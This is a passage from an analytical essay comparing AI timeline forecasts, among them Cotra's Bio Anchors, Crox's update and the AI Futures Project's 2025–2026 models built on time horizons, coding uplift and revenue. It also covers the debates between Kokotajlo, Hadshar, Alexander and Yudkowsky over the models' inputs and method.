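The guess about current abilities therefore moved the date more than the measured growth rates did, though it rests on much less evidence. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. This uncertainty matters less when effective compute grows quickly. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 35 times more effective compute, by interpolation in Davidson's model. That increase takes about a year and a half at 12x growth a year, but would have taken almost four years at 2.5x.

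### Why the AI 2027 team moved to later dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project announced a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but it simulates in more detail how compute, research staff and AI assistance affect the pace of progress.

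With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. This comparison uses the version of the April model in which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. The team divided the five-year shift as follows.

| Change | Delay | What kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI help speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years | Structure |
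| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labor | About 1 year | Structure |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year | Inputs |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year | Inputs |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from observing that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the median forecast. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model.

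Two mistakes led the April model to overstate how much AI help would speed up progress. First, it assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so the same effort achieves less over time. Second, the model overestimated the speedup from systems on the way to a superhuman coder. A system halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the eventual speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast (an invented figure), the halfway system would make it three times as fast. A bug in the code caused about half of the overestimate for these intermediate systems.

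More accurate inputs would not have fixed either mistake. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. The model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he published 2030 as his own median because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, AI Futures Project had decided that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way to set the requirement. Nobody knew what finite horizon, if any, would correspond to an "automated coder", defined as AI that the leading company would value more than all its human programmers. The team kept the time horizon but added two alternatives, coding uplift and company revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

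The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, an automated coder corresponds to *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months to wait = *d* × log2[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those figures give 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months, until about spring 2028. Raising the requirement to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. By contrast, Lifland's April 2025 forecast had an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years for the required time horizon. At his median doubling time, moving from the bottom of that range to the top adds more than five years.

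The weak point is now the estimate of current uplift. The wait is 44 months starting from 1.04x, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, and 13 months starting from the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Still, researchers can measure current uplift better with more work, but no experiment could have settled which time horizon is long enough.

For the revenue method, the team used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team extrapolated this relationship to the revenue it expected a company to have when it had just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

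All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the numbers for each method. They acknowledged that they might have favored values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for the full one.

The August update also changed what the team was forecasting. Earlier versions had left it unclear whether the dates allowed for government intervention. The new dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If regulators hold back training runs and the automated coder arrives in 2032, the delay won't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

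### Did the ranges get wider?

| Revision | Main change | Median date | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Lower bar and smaller requirement | 2050 to 2040 | Narrower |
| Crox, 2025 | Faster growth and smaller requirement | 2040 to about 2030 | Scenarios without probabilities |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Structure | Three to five years later | Widened by hand |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | More inputs, and a condition | Slightly earlier | Differs by author |

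In December 2025, the model's 90th percentile for the automated coder was 2062 with Lifland's inputs. Lifland moved it to 2085 and kept the 10th percentile at mid-2027. Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates back by a year and added probability at both ends, including a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. In the August update, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

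The authors chose these adjustments by judgment, after running the model. Lifland had some evidence for his, because his allowance for unknown errors in the April model had turned out to be justified. Among the inputs, the 2024 estimate of the text supply is higher and has a wider range, which spans a factor of ten, compared with less than four for the old estimate of high-quality text.

### The newest inputs against events in late 2026

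The August model set its capability scale with two fixed numbers, a current score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and growth of 15 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have been about 165 in early November. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score that the assumed growth rate would not have produced until about June 2027. Scores jump when companies release new models, so three months of scores can't establish a new growth rate, but the starting score was soon well out of date.

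Some of the model's other data were even older. Halstead noted that the team had not updated its projections of compute and other inputs since December 2025, and that he now expected more investment in data centers than the team had assumed. Training costs had earlier fallen outside the range given by the tournament's superforecasters because they relied on old numbers.

METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is relevant to estimates of uplift. Kokotajlo's median estimate of 2x was for coding alone, and research as a whole should speed up by less. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in productivity makes algorithmic progress 15% faster. If so, a coding uplift of 2x to 2.5x would make algorithmic progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. METR's central estimate implies a speedup of about 2.6 times for Anthropic, and its lowest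 estimate implies 1.2 times.

Kokotajlo's input was therefore probably too low, though the evidence doesn't clearly rule it out. The team brought its dates forward the same month in response to the assessment.

The August forecasters expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from 10x a year and used medians of 5x to 7x. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune reports that revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, an annual rate of about 4.7x. This is only one quarter of data, but growth seems to have slowed as they expected, and by slightly more than they assumed.

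Kokotajlo had also written down in December 2025 what would change his mind. He wrote that revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and he thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. By November neither the time horizon nor the capabilities index showed any slowdown either, so the evidence of 2026 favored earlier dates by his own test.

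### Would one or two corrections have saved Cotra's model?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that Cotra got the difficult parts right. Her strange hypotheses about the brain and evolution roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. He thinks her forecast would still have looked valuable six years later if her estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress had been correct, and that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would almost have been enough.

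His main evidence is that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. But those numbers alone give late 2034. The 2030 date also depends on Crox's much lower requirement, which is a different kind of correction.

Cotra's own model also limits how far better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for training. Under her "medium-horizon" hypothesis, training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take about 3×10^34 FLOP. Better algorithms halve this every two years, but only down to about 3×10^31 FLOP, a thousandfold reduction. They would reach that limit in 2040 at her rate, or in 2026 if they improved 3x a year. After that, only more physical compute would help.

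A simple calculation using the medium-horizon hypothesis shows how much this matters. It starts from Cotra's 2020 forecasts for 2025, which were $1 billion for the largest training run and 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar. Multiplying them gives 4×10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. Spending then doubles and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, except in the last row, where physical compute grows at the 3.6x a year that Alexander cites.

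| Inputs | Date with Cotra's limit | Date without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2045 | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 2045 | 2033 |
| Algorithms improve 3x and physical compute grows 3.6x a year | 2034 | 2030 |

With the limit in place, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress changes nothing, because algorithms reach the limit before 2045 at either rate. Alexander's claim holds if the limit is also removed. There is a fair case for removing it, since progress at 3x a year would have used up the thousandfold gain by now, and there is no sign that algorithms have stopped improving. But that makes at least two corrections, while Alexander counts one. The full model combines six hypotheses, with limits from a hundredfold to a hundred-thousandfold, so the limit's effect would be less stark there.

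Agreement with today's forecasts is also a weak test of accuracy, because transformative AI has not arrived yet. The 2030 date that Alexander finds reassuring matches what many people currently expect, but if transformative AI arrives in 2045, Cotra's uncorrected model will have been closer.

### The same model with the tournament's inputs

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the inputs implied by the forecasting tournament but kept the original compute requirement. The superforecasters' median inputs moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

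| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The percentages are chances that enough compute is available. The superforecasters' prediction of slow growth in spending made the biggest difference, followed by their forecast for the price of computing. Their prediction of faster algorithmic progress did little to offset these. Hadshar also lengthened their halving time, as Cotra had lengthened hers, and the results hardly changed, which Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains would explain.

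The fastest and slowest rows set every input to an end of its range at once. If the inputs were independent, that would happen far less than one time in ten, so 2065 is more extreme than the end of a 90% range for the date. The inputs are correlated, which makes such a combination more likely than it would otherwise be. Even the fastest inputs gave a later date than Cotra's.

The re-run shows that assumptions about growth in spending and computing prices can move the model's answer by 40 years, but it doesn't show what the superforecasters believed about transformative AI. With their median inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the superforecasters were asked directly for the chance of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of them evidently didn't accept the rest of the model, or thought that having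 enough compute would not by itself lead to such growth.

### Kokotajlo and the guessed requirement

In a 2023 comment on a comparison of Cotra's inputs with the tournament's, Kokotajlo argued that the debate was about the wrong numbers. He considered the compute requirement by far the most important input and the most subjective. Changing only that input in Cotra's model to a value he found reasonable gave a median of about 2030. A high enough requirement could make the date arbitrarily late.

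With Cotra's other inputs, the simple calculation above gives 2030 if the requirement in 2020 was about 2×10^29 FLOP. That is 150,000 times lower than her medium-horizon figure but higher than the lowest of her six hypotheses, 10^28. So Kokotajlo could get his date with a requirement inside the range she had considered. The later revisions also give him some support, since Cotra's most important reasons for her 2022 revision concerned the requirement, and in Crox's update the change in the requirement moved the date further than the change in growth did.

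Hadshar replied that the other inputs matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement, as the shift from 2050 to 2090 shows. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's date would also move noticeably later with the tournament's forecast of almost no growth in spending. Kokotajlo and Cotra roughly agreed about growth, so their disagreement had to be about the requirement, while Cotra and the superforecasters differed sharply on growth.

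An error in the requirement also matters less if effective compute keeps growing fast. At 2.4x a year, the product of Cotra's long-run growth rates, each factor of ten in the requirement adds 2.6 years. At 10.7x, it adds about one. Her lowest and highest hypotheses are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a difference of 34 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. Kokotajlo's criticism was therefore strongest for the slow growth that Cotra had assumed.

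Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement for transformative AI from scaling laws instead of the brain, and it uses newer data for the other inputs. Hadshar reports that its default settings give a median of 2036. Nobody can check either estimate of the requirement until someone builds such a system, but new evidence on spending, chip prices and, less directly, algorithms appears every year.

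### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Yudkowsky thought better numbers would not help, because nobody understood the subject well enough to choose them. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. In a 2025 exchange, he asked Kokotajlo why a model's users don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose the parameters afterwards, if the same model can yield 2030 or 2050 equally well.

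Kokotajlo answered that, in his case, working through Cotra's spreadsheet had shifted his intuitions. He had changed each number to what he thought was right and arrived at about 2030. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition still played a central part in his forecasts.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders illustrates the point with an estimate that multiplies five quantities, where each guess is typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.7, which is why rough estimates often work surprisingly well. But the method fails if one guess could be off by a factor of a million, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help unless at least some of them have a sound basis.

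Different people entered their own numbers into Cotra's model and got dates of 2030, 2050 and 2090, so the model's structure alone ruled out very little. But the 2090 date came from superforecasters' inputs, and by the end of 2024 the cost of training runs had exceeded their range. A reader could reject the date on that evidence, without relying on any intuition about human-level AI.

Alexander wrote in early 2026 that the predicted change of approach had not happened. He considers the bend in time horizons when reasoning models arrived too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Some critics reply that reasoning models are exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let developers improve results without a larger training run. Others answer that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training. Alexander does give Yudkowsky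 credit for a related argument that if deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's either way.

The AI Futures Project's newer models incorporate part of Yudkowsky's criticism. They extrapolate from what AI systems can already do instead of deriving the compute requirement from the brain. They keep Cotra's accounting of effective compute, and Kokotajlo describes his work as building on hers, though Yudkowsky's side disputes that description. The model still depends on a guess about what uplift, revenue or time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.
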